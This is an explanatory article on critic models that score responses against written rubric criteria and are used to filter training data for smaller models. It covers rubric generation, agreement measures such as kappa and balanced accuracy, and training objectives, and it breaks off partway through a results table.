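# Critic models that score text against stated criteria and filter training data for smaller models

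## What a critic model is and why it is used to filter training data

A critic model, or critic, is a language model trained to score a response to a request against a written criterion, often with a short justification. Developers use critics to grade the output of other models, supply rewards during training and select training data. To select data, developers score a large pool of machine-written examples with the critic, discard those with low scores, and train another model, usually a smaller one, on the rest.

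### From request to student

The process starts with a request, such as one for a 500-word summary of a company's quarterly results for readers who know no finance. A large model, called the teacher, writes one or more candidate responses. A person, or more often another model, writes the criteria, each of which is a single requirement for the response. One criterion might be that the summary explains every financial term at first use, and another might be that every figure matches the company's report. The criteria, along with any weights and any descriptions of weak or strong responses, make up the rubric.

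The critic scores each criterion separately. Suppose it gives a summary 9, 8, 8, 7 and 3 out of 10 on five criteria, for an unweighted average of 7.0. A rule then determines which examples to keep, such as everything above a fixed score, the best half of the pool, or the best candidate for each request. The share of examples kept is the selection rate. The student is then further trained to reproduce the remaining responses, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Its training data doesn't include the scores, the criteria or the discarded responses. The critic affects the student only through the choice of examples, so filtering cannot teach the student anything that the teacher did not write.

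Wu, Mei and colleagues (2025), in *WritingBench*, applied this whole sequence to writing tasks. They used a language model to write criteria for each request, scored the responses with a critic of 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), and kept 12,000 of the original 24,000 examples. Their student models had 7 and 8 billion parameters.

### Critics, prompted judges and reward models

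A prompted judge is a general-purpose language model instructed by prompt to score a response or pick the better of two. Its output may look identical to a critic's, but it has not been trained to grade. For example, an open model with grading instructions in its prompt is a prompted judge, and it becomes a critic after fine-tuning on thousands of graded examples.

A reward model is specially trained, usually on people's or models' preferences between responses, but the standard kind receives no criterion. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) describes the usual construction as a language model that outputs a single score for the response instead of text. That score reflects whatever the raters preferred. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a preference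 between two responses combines every consideration into one verdict, without recording which aspects were right or wrong. A reward model might give one summary 1.7 and its rival 0.9, and a reader couldn't tell from either score whether the figures in the summary match the report. A user also can't give the reward model a new criterion, whereas a critic takes the criterion as part of its input.

A critic model's score should depend on the criterion in its prompt; a critic that ignores the criterion is in effect a reward model. Huang, Qu and colleagues (2024), in *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation*, tested four judges that other groups had fine-tuned in 2023. For two of them, Auto-J and Prometheus, naming the aspect to assess in the prompt made little difference on tests of factuality and toxicity. Auto-J was right on 58.3% of one set of factual questions when the prompt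 named the aspect and on 59.6% when it didn't.

### What training a critic saves, and what it costs

To filter 24,000 responses on five criteria each, a critic has to return 120,000 separate scores. Wu and colleagues say they trained a critic because of the computational overhead of large judges. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), who score the work of coding agents in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, call general-purpose models too slow and expensive to use at scale.

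The cost of scoring depends heavily on the judge. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) measured the cost of grading medical answers with prompted judges. Claude Opus 4.6, given one criterion per call, cost $133.20 per thousand answers at an average of 11.6 criteria each, or a little over one cent per scoring. At that rate, 120,000 scorings cost about $1,400. The open model Gemma 4 31B, given up to three criteria per call, cost $0.77 per thousand answers, or about $8 for the same job. Its verdicts matched those of three frontier judges around 85% of the time. Long documents would raise both costs, since each Opus call had only about 1,700 tokens (word fragments) of input. Even so, price alone no longer justifies training a critic for a single pass over 24,000 examples.

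The case is better when the scoring never stops. A teacher that writes eight candidates per request raises the count to 960,000, and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises against the scorer over and over, needs fresh scores at every step. Xie and colleagues measured the saving there. They trained a small classifier on the internal activations of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, using 3,766 verdicts from GPT-4o that cost them about $2.43. A prompted judge of 8 billion parameters needed 10.7 times as much judging time over the same training run, and it produced a slightly worse model at the end. (The run as a whole took only 1.26 times as long, because many judging calls ran in parallel and the other steps of training took the same time either way.)

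When prompted to give verdicts on science answers, a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 0.44 on macro-F1, a measure that averages performance on satisfied and unsatisfied criteria and reaches 1 for a perfect scorer. The same model scored 0.84 with a trained classifier on top. Training can therefore make a usable scorer out of a model far too small to serve as a prompted judge.

The drawback of this approach is a narrower model. JudgeLM, one of the four judges that Huang and colleagues examined, matched the reference verdicts on 82.4% of its own test set, close to GPT-4's 84.2%. When the researchers gave it pairs in which the wrong answer was more fluent or more elaborate, it chose correctly in only 23% to 47% of cases, depending on the set, which is worse than random guessing. GPT-4 chose correctly in 64% to 77%.

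Newer models have the same weakness. Lukassen and colleagues tested eight "typed decision models", trained scorers that return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. These cost about a thirty-seventh as much as prompted judges of 2026 but were more biased. When the better of two answers was given an emotional tone, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%, which is alarming for anyone who filters prose. However, in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared two such models with some of the cheaper prompted judges on criteria that people had already labelled. The prompted judges cost 16 to 357 times as much and were significantly more accurate in at most 6 of 27 comparisons.

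A critic also inherits the errors in its training labels, which usually come from another model. Xie and colleagues checked 600 of GPT-4o's verdicts by hand and agreed with 90.9% of them, weighted by importance. The disagreements clustered on softer criteria such as completeness, specificity and clarity. A critic that copied GPT-4o perfectly would repeat those mistakes. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports biased scores in JudgeLM-100K, a popular training set for judges, and warns that any model trained on it can learn the bias.

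### Measuring agreement

Four statistics recur in the evidence on critics, and they can give very different impressions of the same scorer.

Pairwise agreement is how often a scorer and a human rater prefer the same one of two responses. If the critic scores the rater's choice higher in 150 of 200 pairs, agreement is 75%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Correlation measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose a person gives four essays 2, 4, 6 and 8, and a critic gives them 6, 7, 8 and 9. The correlation is 1, but a filter that keeps essays scored 7 or more would keep three using the critic's scores and only one using the person's. A high correlation is therefore not enough when a filter uses a fixed threshold.

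The other two statistics suit yes-or-no verdicts, the form that *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) prefers because human labellers can reproduce such verdicts more reliably than graded scores. Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here P_o is the observed agreement, and P_e is the agreement expected if each rater gave verdicts at random, at their own usual rate. For example, two raters who each mark half of 100 criteria as satisfied would be expected to agree on 50 by chance. If they agree on 80, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6.

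Balanced accuracy is the average of a critic's accuracy on satisfied criteria and its accuracy on unsatisfied ones. A critic that is right on 81 of 90 satisfied criteria and 5 of 10 unsatisfied ones has a raw accuracy of 86% but a balanced accuracy of (90% + 50%) / 2 = 70%.

The gap between those last two figures matters a great deal for filtering, because teachers are competent and most of their responses satisfy most criteria. Where people judge 90% of criteria satisfied, a critic that marks everything as satisfied agrees with them 90% of the time. It has detected nothing, and a filter built on it would discard nothing. Three imaginary critics, each with 90% raw agreement over 100 criteria, show how little that number settles:

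| Critic | Criteria truly satisfied | Raw agreement | Kappa | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks everything satisfied | 90 | 90% | 0.00 | 50% |
| Catches 5 of 10 failures, wrongly fails 5 of 90 | 90 | 90% | 0.44 | 72% |
| Right on 45 of 50 satisfied and 45 of 50 failed | 50 | 90% | 0.80 | 90% |

Real data show the same pattern. In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) had three people rate each of several thousand commonsense statements, and the raters accepted the large majority. Raw agreement was 90.5%, but Fleiss' kappa, a version for more than two raters, was only 0.41. Plesner and colleagues report almost the same raw agreement, 90.8%, between Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but with a kappa of 0.81. This implies a chance agreement of about 52%, so the verdicts must have split fairly evenly. The usual labels for kappa values help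 little because papers apply them differently. West and colleagues call 0.41 moderate, while *AdversaBench* (2026) uses that word only for values from 0.6 to 0.8.

A kappa near zero may only mean that the test had too few failures to show how well the judge works. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a study of rule-breaking by coding agents, one prompted judge had a kappa of 0.85 against human labels on one kind of violation, but slightly below zero on two others despite high raw agreement. Those two kinds were so rare that a few disagreements were enough to lower kappa that far.

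*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) recommends balanced accuracy for evaluating judges because it does not change with the share of failures. In one of its examples, 83 of 1,000 responses contain a violation. Judge A has a raw accuracy of 85% and Judge B 90%, but A catches 63 violations and B only 47. If a filter discarded every response a judge flagged, violations would make up 2.5% of the responses left by A and 4.1% of those left by B. A would also discard 133 sound responses, compared with B's 69, which is acceptable if the teacher model can easily write more. Balanced accuracy ranks A higher, at 81% to B's 75%. However, it requires treating one set of labels as the truth, which is reasonable for rule violations but less so for essay quality, where two careful readers may differ. For essay quality, it is fairer to compare the kappa between a critic and a person with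 the kappa between two people.

### A short history

Before critic models, there were reward models, which researchers from 2017 on trained on human comparisons of two outputs and used to guide the training of other models. By 2021, West and colleagues had trained a classifier on 10,000 human judgments and used it to filter out false or clumsy statements that GPT-3 had written. They called it a critic, although it took no criterion as input. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned models on critiques that people had written. Human raters found about 50% more flaws in summaries with the models' help. The researchers treated detecting a flaw in a response and describing it as separate tasks, and found no clear evidence that the second ability catches up with the first as models grow. A critic's written justification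 may therefore not fully explain its score.

Prompted judges came into use in 2023, when Zheng and colleagues showed that GPT-4's verdicts on chatbot answers tracked human preferences. Within months, other groups were fine-tuning small models, including JudgeLM and Prometheus, to imitate such verdicts. Most evaluations of writing still scored every text on the same few dimensions, such as fluency and coherence. In 2025, Wu and colleagues instead generated five new criteria for each request. By 2026, selecting fine-tuning data by rubric was common enough that *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, gave it a separate heading. The survey's examples there were step-by-step records of software agents rather than prose.

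## Where the criteria come from and what makes one usable

Suppose a head teacher gives a model a notice from the local council and asks for a letter of 250 to 300 words to parents, many of whom are still learning English. The letter must explain that the school pool will close for repairs and where swimming lessons will take place until it reopens. A critic can score the letter only on criteria that a person or a model has written down. Developers have used a single list of criteria for all texts, a separate list for each domain, or a separate list for each request.

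### One list for everything, for a domain or for a request

The simplest approach is to score every text against the same fixed list of criteria. Wu and colleagues cite SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark that uses three dimensions, and LongBench-Write, a test of long outputs that uses six. A person can check a list that short by hand, and a score of 7 refers to the same qualities for every text. But an elegant 450-word letter with the wrong reopening date can still be "fluent, coherent and relevant". According to Wu and colleagues, fixed criteria miss the conventions of particular kinds of writing, explicit requirements on style, format and length, and the use of source material. Such requirements are common in WritingBench, where 498 of the 1,000 requests involve a format, 442 a style and 222 a length. The average request is 1,699 tokens long, including its source material.

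In an early comparison with human raters by Wu and colleagues, the domain lists did worst of the three, below even the single global list. Experts had designed the domain lists, and the researchers attribute the result to the variety of requests within a domain rather than to the lists themselves. Their Education domain contains lesson plans, comments on students' work, school advertising and scripts for parents' meetings. A criterion about learning objectives suits a lesson plan, but the letter about the pool would lose marks for having none. HelloBench, another writing test, uses a narrower list for each task, but every request within a task still gets the same one.

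A list of criteria written for each request can name the word limit, the dates and the readers. But scores for different requests are then no longer comparable, and nobody can read all 120,000 criteria for a pool like the one in WritingBench. Bad criteria can also make judges less accurate. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* reports that carelessly generated rubrics cut GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench, a test of choosing the better of two answers, from 55.6% without a rubric to 42.9%. On a different set of 1,147 difficult pairs, replacing model-written rubrics with human ones improved judges' accuracy by 27% on average.

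### Writing criteria from the request

Wu and colleagues use a single prompt to instruct Claude 3.7 to write five strict criteria that bring out subtle differences in quality. The prompt includes the request but no response to it. Each criterion has a name, a description, and a sentence for each of five score ranges (1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 and 9–10). The researchers chose five criteria because that number is common in other evaluations. They chose Claude 3.7 because its criteria were more varied and complete than GPT-4o's. People then checked that the benchmark's criteria were reasonable.

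The score levels are the weak point. For every criterion, the template in the prompt describes 7–8 as generally strong with minor shortcomings and 5–6 as adequate with some minor issues. If the model only adapts those phrases, the descriptions specify how good a response must be to earn a 7 but not what the critic should look for in the text.

In *Writer-R1*, Zhao, Zu and colleagues (2026) split the job into three steps, which they call Inductive Rubric Generation. They use Qwen3-32B, an open model, for all three.

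First, the model generates 15 to 20 candidate dimensions, each with an explanation of what it assesses, why it matters and what evidence would show it. At least half must be specific to the request. For the pool letter, the candidates might include simple vocabulary, short sentences, ease of reading, correct dates, reassurance and what children should bring.

Next, the model selects and merges candidates until 5 to 8 remain, keeping those that matter to the task, that a reader can observe in the response, and that add something the others lack. It would probably merge simple vocabulary, short sentences and ease of reading into one dimension. Without merging, the total score would count the same quality several times. The first list is long to avoid omissions, since a response gets no credit for meeting a requirement that isn't listed.

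Finally, a separate model call for each dimension writes five to eight score levels, each two points wide. Neighbouring levels must differ in something observable. For argument quality, one level might require relevant evidence, the next evidence that supports the conclusion, and the one above that an explanation of why the evidence supports it.

Varying the number of levels also changes how much each dimension counts toward the score. Zhao and colleagues add up the points and divide by the maximum possible, so a dimension with eight levels (16 points) counts 1.6 times as much as one with five (10 points), whether or not it is more important.

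The procedure takes seven to ten calls per request instead of one. Its rubrics raised the student's score by 0.097 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with rubrics that the same model wrote in a single call. The students in that experiment also received the rubrics in their prompts, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better selection of training examples. To produce new rubrics with less compute, the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 19,000 pairs of requests and finished rubrics. It writes a whole rubric in one call.

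### Writing criteria from a better and a worse response

A model that writes criteria from the request alone has to predict how responses will differ. The contrastive method gives it a better response and a worse one, and derives the criteria from their differences. The prompt in *QUBRIC* (2026) starts with explicit constraints, such as word limits and format, then has the model turn the better response's strengths and the worse one's flaws into criteria. For example, if the worse response is a letter that never says where lessons will take place, the model adds the criterion that the letter names the replacement pool.

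In *OpenRubrics*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a large dataset of rubrics from pairs of responses with a known preference. For each pair, a model wrote a rubric containing two types of criteria: hard rules, which are explicit requirements in the request, and principles, which are broader qualities such as sound reasoning or consistent style. The same model then judged the pair with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers discarded the rubric if the verdict contradicted the known preference. They trained a second model on the remaining rubrics to write new ones from the request alone, which suits a training filter because nobody has yet ranked the responses it scores.

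A useless rubric can easily pass the consistency check, because a capable judge often picks the better response with no rubric at all. A rubric can also pass for the wrong reason. If the original raters favoured longer answers, a criterion that rewards extra detail will reproduce their preferences.

*CDRRM* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) analyses the responses before writing any criteria. A judge first picks the dimensions that matter for the request and assesses each response on them. It must support every assessment with a quotation from the request and another from the response. If the request forbids Python code, for instance, the judge quotes that instruction and the offending code. A teacher model then turns the differences between the two assessments into a short rubric, which must pass the same kind of consistency check. With rubrics from a generator trained on only 3,000 examples,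 an off-the-shelf 8-billion-parameter judge averaged 85.8% on three preference benchmarks. Fine-tuning the judge as well raised that to 87.0%.

The same paper supports short rubrics with a deletion test. The researchers removed up to three criteria at random from each rubric in a training set and retrained the scorer. Its accuracy of 95.65% changed by at most 0.42 points, and they concluded that many of the criteria were redundant. But the result would be the same if the scorer made little use of the rubrics.

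Hard rules are also easier to apply than principles. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) uses both types, and its judge was more accurate on pairs that hard rules decided. The two responses tied on hard rules in 41–42% of pairs, and in those pairs the average score on principles favoured the better response only 58–59% of the time. This is a problem for writing, where responses from a good teacher will often tie on length and format and differ in style.

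### A bad criterion and its repair

A first draft of a rubric for the pool letter might look like this:

1. The letter is between 250 and 300 words long.
2. The letter states that the pool is closed from 3 March to 11 April.
3. The letter states that lessons will take place at Millbrook Leisure Centre.
4. The letter explains every building term that it takes from the notice.
5. The letter is clear and has an appropriate tone.

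The first four criteria are usable. They meet most of the tests in *From Structure to Validity* (2026), which says a criterion should be concrete, verifiable, unambiguous, specific to the task, able to separate good responses from bad, and atomic. An atomic criterion contains exactly one requirement that a response can fail independently. Whether the four criteria separate good letters from bad depends on the letters. For example, the second criterion can't separate them if every letter gets the dates right.

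The second and third criteria also contain the facts they test. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) uses Canada as an example, where "mentions the capital city" is a bad criterion and "mentions that the capital city is Ottawa" is a good one. In *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), the criteria must include such facts because the scorer reads only the response and one criterion. It could not check "the dates match the notice" without the notice. But a wrong date in the criterion would count against every correct letter.

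The fifth criterion is vague, double-barrelled and partly a duplicate of the fourth. Two scorers may disagree about which tone is appropriate. A clear letter in a cold tone meets half of the requirement and fails the other half, so neither yes nor no is correct. An unexplained building term makes a letter less clear, so the letter loses marks for the same flaw under both criteria.

The author can fix it by dropping "clear" and replacing the reference to tone with something a scorer can find in the letter: "The letter acknowledges that the closure will inconvenience families." On a ten-point scale, a letter with no acknowledgement would score 1–2 and one with a stock apology 5–6. A letter that mentions a particular difficulty, such as a later finish on lesson days, and says what the school will do about it would score 9–10.

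Scorers should agree more often on the new version, but it measures only one visible sign of the quality the head teacher cares about. A cold letter with one well-made apology would score higher than a warm letter that never mentions inconvenience.

Critics can also misjudge negatively worded criteria. *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) describes a medical criterion that a response meets only if it does not ask the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly wrote that one response had asked for more information and therefore failed, but then marked the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna, another small model, also marked it as met for the same response.

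### How to find faulty criteria

Models are poor at inspecting criteria, so using one to check all 120,000 would be unreliable. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) lists nine faults in rubrics: criteria that are vague, bundled, duplicated, missing, irrelevant or too rigid, criteria that the scorer cannot verify, criteria that a response can satisfy without being good, and weights that don't match importance. The researchers damaged 60 expert-written rubrics in known ways. Claude Opus 4.8 correctly diagnosed 56.7% of the damaged and undamaged rubrics together, and it recognised only 18% of the undamaged ones as sound.

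A simple classifier that used 17 measurements of each rubric identified the fault 75.0% of the time, but it needed the undamaged original for comparison, which a developer with a new rubric doesn't have. Aich and colleagues also report that 10 of 48 expert rubrics gave more weight to less essential requirements. GPT-5.5 decided what was essential by playing a panel of personas, so this may be a disagreement between a model and the experts rather than a mistake by the experts.

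Applying the criteria to real responses and looking at the pattern of verdicts is more informative. *Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás et al., 2026) did this for 1,000 conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. GPT-5.2 wrote 12,920 yes-or-no criteria, using three strong models' responses to each conversation as references. Three judges then applied the criteria to responses from 16 models. Five filters removed the faulty criteria, and the first three filters in the table required at least two of the three judges to agree. The last column shows how each fault would affect a filter for training data.

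| Fault | How Prosa detects it | Likely effect on a training filter |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | All 16 models pass | Raises every score, so a fixed threshold lets more through |
| Impossible | All 16 models fail | Lowers every score, so a fixed threshold lets less through |
| Misaligned | The two best models fail and the worst one passes | Favours worse responses |
| Unstable | The verdict changes across three identical runs | Makes selection partly random |
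| Empty question | No criterion for the question survives | Leaves the request without a score |

The filters removed 4,512 criteria (34.9%) and 19 questions. The average gap between neighbouring models in the ranking grew by 47%, from 2.22 to 3.26 points out of 100, mostly because scores are now divided by a smaller total. A criterion that every model passes adds to that total but not to the difference between two models. If all the deleted criteria had been trivial or impossible, every gap would have grown by 54%. All three judges now rank the 16 models in the same order, which is a better sign that the filters helped. Before filtering, the two judges that differed most agreed on 14 of the 16 places.

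The test for misaligned criteria assumes that the models with the highest overall scores write the better response in each case. If those models share a fault, such as wordiness, a good criterion for brevity will look misaligned and be removed. Malaquias Junior and colleagues leave a comparison with human judgments to future work.

Tkachenko and colleagues use a more gradual version of this test. They collect five responses from a strong model and three from a weak one, have each response scored three times on every criterion, and subtract the weak model's pass rate from the strong model's. They drop any criterion with a result below −0.10. For example, if the strong model passes 60% of the time and the weak one 80%, the result is −0.20 and the criterion is dropped.

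Deleting criteria cannot reveal what a rubric leaves out, so the method also includes a search for gaps. One model writes deliberately bad responses that the current rubric might fail to penalise. A reviewer model that has not been shown the rubric lists the defects, and each relevant defect that the rubric doesn't cover becomes a new criterion. Across four benchmarks with expert-written rubrics, the resulting rankings of responses matched the experts' rubrics 9% better than those of the best rival method.

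### Clearer criteria that people agree with no more than before

Prosa treats an unstable verdict as a reason to delete a criterion. Another option is to rewrite any criterion on which judges disagree. Han and Kim tested this in October 2026, having fixed their hypotheses and statistical tests in advance.

The researchers took the original scoring guidelines from three datasets that already had human ratings: news summaries (SummEval), medical conversations (HealthBench) and general dialogue (USR). They split the guidelines into 75 smaller criteria and had five judges from three companies apply them to a fifth of the material. Claude Opus 5.5 then rewrote the most disputed criteria, up to half of the criteria for each quality and never more than five. It saw the examples the judges disagreed on and their reasons, but no human ratings. As a control, it rewrote an equal number of other criteria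 in the same way. The judges then scored the remaining material using the criteria before and after rewriting, the original guidelines, and three other variants. The study used 129,770 judge requests in total.

On the news summaries, the judges agreed with each other more. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement among any number of raters and corrects for chance, started at 0.577 and rose by 0.069 (95% confidence interval for the increase, 0.046 to 0.092). It ended 0.074 above the control, so the gain came from rewriting the disputed criteria in particular. Agreement with the human experts did not improve. Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, changed by −0.007 (interval −0.037 to 0.021).

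| Change from the original guidelines | Agreement among judges | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| News summaries | +0.069 | −0.007 |
| Medical conversations | −0.012 | −0.023 |
| General dialogue | +0.027 | +0.005 |

On the other two datasets, no change met the study's standard for an effect. The figures in the last column are not comparable across datasets, because the measure of agreement with people differs between them. The medical result is weak evidence either way, because the edits affected only 5 of 34 criteria and about 15% of the test items. The editor and three of the five judges were also Claude models, so those judges may have been especially likely to interpret the editor's wording the same way.

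The likely explanation for the news summaries is that an ambiguous criterion can be read in several ways. The editor picks one reading and all the judges adopt it, but nothing in the procedure shows which reading the human raters had in mind. For the pool letter, an editor could define "appropriate tone" as including an apology, and five judges would then agree on which letters contain one, even though parents might care far more about whether the letter sounds friendly.

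Rewriting the undisputed criteria gave slightly higher agreement with people than rewriting the disputed ones on all three datasets, although each difference was small enough to be due to chance. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement among judges to find the ambiguous criteria, then using a small set of human labels or the original instructions to decide what those criteria should mean.

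## How a critic is trained

Training has to teach a critic one mapping, from a request $q$, a response $r$ and a criterion $c$ to a score $s$ and a justification $j$:

$$(q, r, c) \mapsto (s, j)$$

If the input is a draft of the school pool letter and the criterion that it explains every building term, a good output might be a score of 5 and the remark that the draft explains "resurfacing" but not "grouting". A training set contains thousands of inputs like this, each labelled with a score, a verdict or a full critique. Developers must choose who supplies the labels and how to penalise the model when its output differs from them.

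### Labels from a stronger model

Most critics learn from a larger model, which can score any response on any criterion for a small fee. An early example is Prometheus, from 2023. According to *Prometheus 2* (Kim, Suk and colleagues, 2024), the first model's training set had 1,000 criteria, 20,000 requests and 100,000 responses, with 20,000 at each score from 1 to 5. The input included a description of every score level and a reference answer. The model learned to write feedback in the style of GPT-4 and then give a score.

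On new requests built in the same way, the 13-billion-parameter version's scores had a correlation of 0.860 with GPT-4's. On FLASK, a test that also has human scores, the correlation was 0.449 with people and only 0.462 with a later GPT-4. GPT-4's labels therefore don't explain the whole drop, most of which came with the unfamiliar requests, responses and criteria.

For Prometheus 2, Kim and colleagues paired up the same responses to make 200,000 comparisons, each with a criterion. They trained one copy of a model to score single responses and another to choose between two, then combined the parameters of the two copies. In its simplest form, the combination is a weighted average:

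$$\theta = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{score}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{pair}}$$

The larger version's scores had a correlation of 0.898 with GPT-4's on data similar to its training data, and 0.555 with people's on FLASK. Mixtral, the model it was trained from, reached 0.673 and 0.420 when prompted to act as a judge. Training raised both correlations, but it raised the one with GPT-4 more.

*Training Language Models to Critique with Multi-Agent Feedback* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) pooled critiques from four models to limit the errors that a critic inherits from a single teacher. Each model listed the flaws it found in a response, with the location, a suggested fix and a severity for each. GPT-4 then assessed every flaw and merged the valid ones into a final critique. This produced 32,100 training examples. A model fine-tuned on them beat models fine-tuned on two other datasets, one more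 than three times as large and the other more than eight times, by about 22% on average on each of two tests of critique. But GPT-4 was both one of the four critics and the arbiter, so pooling would not correct its regular misjudgments.

In *CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 wrote criteria for answers to maths and reasoning questions and scored each answer from 0 to 5. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the same answers independently, and the researchers kept an example only when all three scores matched. They also had GPT-5 write extra answers at any quality level that was missing for a question, because a critic that never sees bad answers is unlikely to learn to recognise them. The resulting training set had 1.18 million examples, each with a score, a reason, a suggested change and a rewritten answer.

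The best CriticGen model had a correlation of 0.956 with the test labels, compared with 0.921 for GPT-5 as a prompted judge. GPT-5 supplied those labels, so the higher correlation doesn't show that CriticGen is the better judge. The test examples had also passed the three-way check, so cases on which strong models disagree were missing from both training and testing. Such cases are probably common in prose, and a human opinion would be most useful for them. Du and colleagues list long-form writing among the areas they have yet to test.

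### Labels from people

Human comparisons come without reasons, so developers who want a critic that explains its verdicts usually have a model write the reasons. In *CompassJudger-2*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct pairs of responses with a known winner. It wrote eight judgments per pair, each covering the user's demand, the strengths and weaknesses of both responses, and a verdict. The researchers trained only on judgments whose verdict matched the label. They applied a similar check to public datasets of judgments from before October 2024, many of them written by ChatGPT. The newer Qwen model rewrote these judgments, and the researchers kept each rewrite that agreed with the human label.

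Humans assign the verdicts in such data, and a model then generates likely reasons for them. *When Rubrics Change* (2026) describes an essay scorer trained on the same kind of data. A separate model wrote a short explanation of why each essay deserved its human label, and Llama 3.1 8B learned to write the explanation followed by the label. This is risky because a capable model can produce a plausible argument for almost any label, so if a tired rater gave a good essay a low mark, the critic learns to justify the mistake.

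For maths and factual questions, a known answer can replace the human rater, but a task like writing a letter to parents has no answer key. The CompassJudger-2 training set includes judgments of answers to standard exam questions, and the researchers checked those judgments against the answer key.

Critiques written by people supply the reasons directly, but they are expensive. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had them for only 12,000 of its 60,000 pairs. Training models only to imitate these critiques raised the average accuracy of Gemma3-12B on seven preference tests from 63.1% to 65.2%, but lowered that of the smaller Qwen3-4B from 62.9% to 61.4%. The mixed results may be because people mention only what decided the matter for them, so a model can copy the form of a critique without learning what to look for.

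### Four training objectives

The commonest method is supervised fine-tuning on the critique as text. If $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the justification and the score, the next-token loss is:

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid q, r, c, y_{<t})$$

Each term in the loss is large when the model gave the correct next token a low probability. The method needs a complete written output for every training example, and it produces a critic that can explain its scores.

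Next-token cross-entropy loss has two weaknesses for teaching a critic to score. If the justification is 99 tokens long and the score is one token, the score contributes only one of the loss's 100 terms. The loss also does not depend on how far a wrong score is from the label. If the label is 8 and the model gives 8 a probability of 40%, the penalty is the same whether the other 60% is on 7 or on 2.

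A score head avoids both problems. This is a small extra layer that converts the model's internal activations into a number, and developers can train it by regression on the squared error:

$$L_{\text{reg}} = \big(s_\theta(q,r,c) - s^*\big)^2$$

Here $s^*$ is the labelled score. If it is 8, predicting 7 gives a loss of 1, while predicting 2 gives a loss of 36. The data need only contain scores, and the critic returns only a score. When raters disagree, the loss pulls the prediction towards their average. If one rater gives an essay 4 and another gives it 8, the prediction with the lowest average loss is 6, even though neither rater would agree with that score.

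For yes-or-no criteria, the usual loss is binary cross-entropy, where $y$ is 1 for a satisfied criterion and 0 for an unsatisfied one, and $p$ is the predicted probability that it is satisfied:

$$L_{\text{yes/no}} = -\,y\log p - (1-y)\log(1-p)$$

Comparisons call for the Bradley-Terry loss. It assumes that the chance of one response beating another depends on the difference between their scores:

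$$L_{\text{BT}} = -\log \sigma(s_w - s_l), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

The preferred response has score $s_w$ and the other has score $s_l$. If these scores are 1.7 and 0.9, the predicted probability of the human choice is σ(1.7 − 0.9) = σ(0.8), or 69%, and the loss is 0.37. If the scores are reversed, the loss is 1.17.

This loss makes it hard to justify filtering a whole dataset with a single cut-off score. Both responses in a pair answer the same request, and adding 100 to every score would leave the loss unchanged. A developer can use the scores to pick the best of eight letters written for the same request, but nothing in the training makes a 1.2 for a letter equivalent to a 1.2 for a short story.

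In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own judgments and receives a reward when the verdict is right. The simplest reward is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. A common version samples several judgments of the same input and compares each reward $R_k$ with the group's average:

$$A_k = R_k - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} R_i$$

Training makes judgments with a positive $A_k$ more likely and judgments with a negative $A_k$ less likely. If six of eight judgments are correct, $A_k$ is +0.25 for each correct one and −0.75 for each wrong one. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every $A_k$ is zero and the model learns nothing from that input. The training data only needs to contain the right verdicts, because the model produces the reasoning itself.

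| Objective | Labels needed | What the critic returns | Suitability for a filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token loss | Written justification and score | Justification and score | Allows a fixed cut-off |
| Regression or yes/no loss on a score head | Score or verdict for each criterion | A number | Allows a fixed cut-off |
| Bradley-Terry loss | Preferred response in each pair | A number | Ranks responses to one request |
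| Reinforcement learning | Correct verdict | Reasoning and verdict | Depends on whether the verdict is a score or a choice |

Xie and colleagues compared some of these options on the same models. They took verdicts from the text the model wrote, from the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No", and from a linear classifier trained on its activations with the yes/no loss. They did this with and without first fine-tuning the model to write GPT-4o's verdicts. The results below are for the 1.7-billion-parameter model, measured by weighted accuracy on the general test and macro-F1 on the science test.

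| Source of the verdict | General, original model | General, fine-tuned | Science, original model | Science, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written text | 0.518 | 0.902 | 0.443 | 0.708 |
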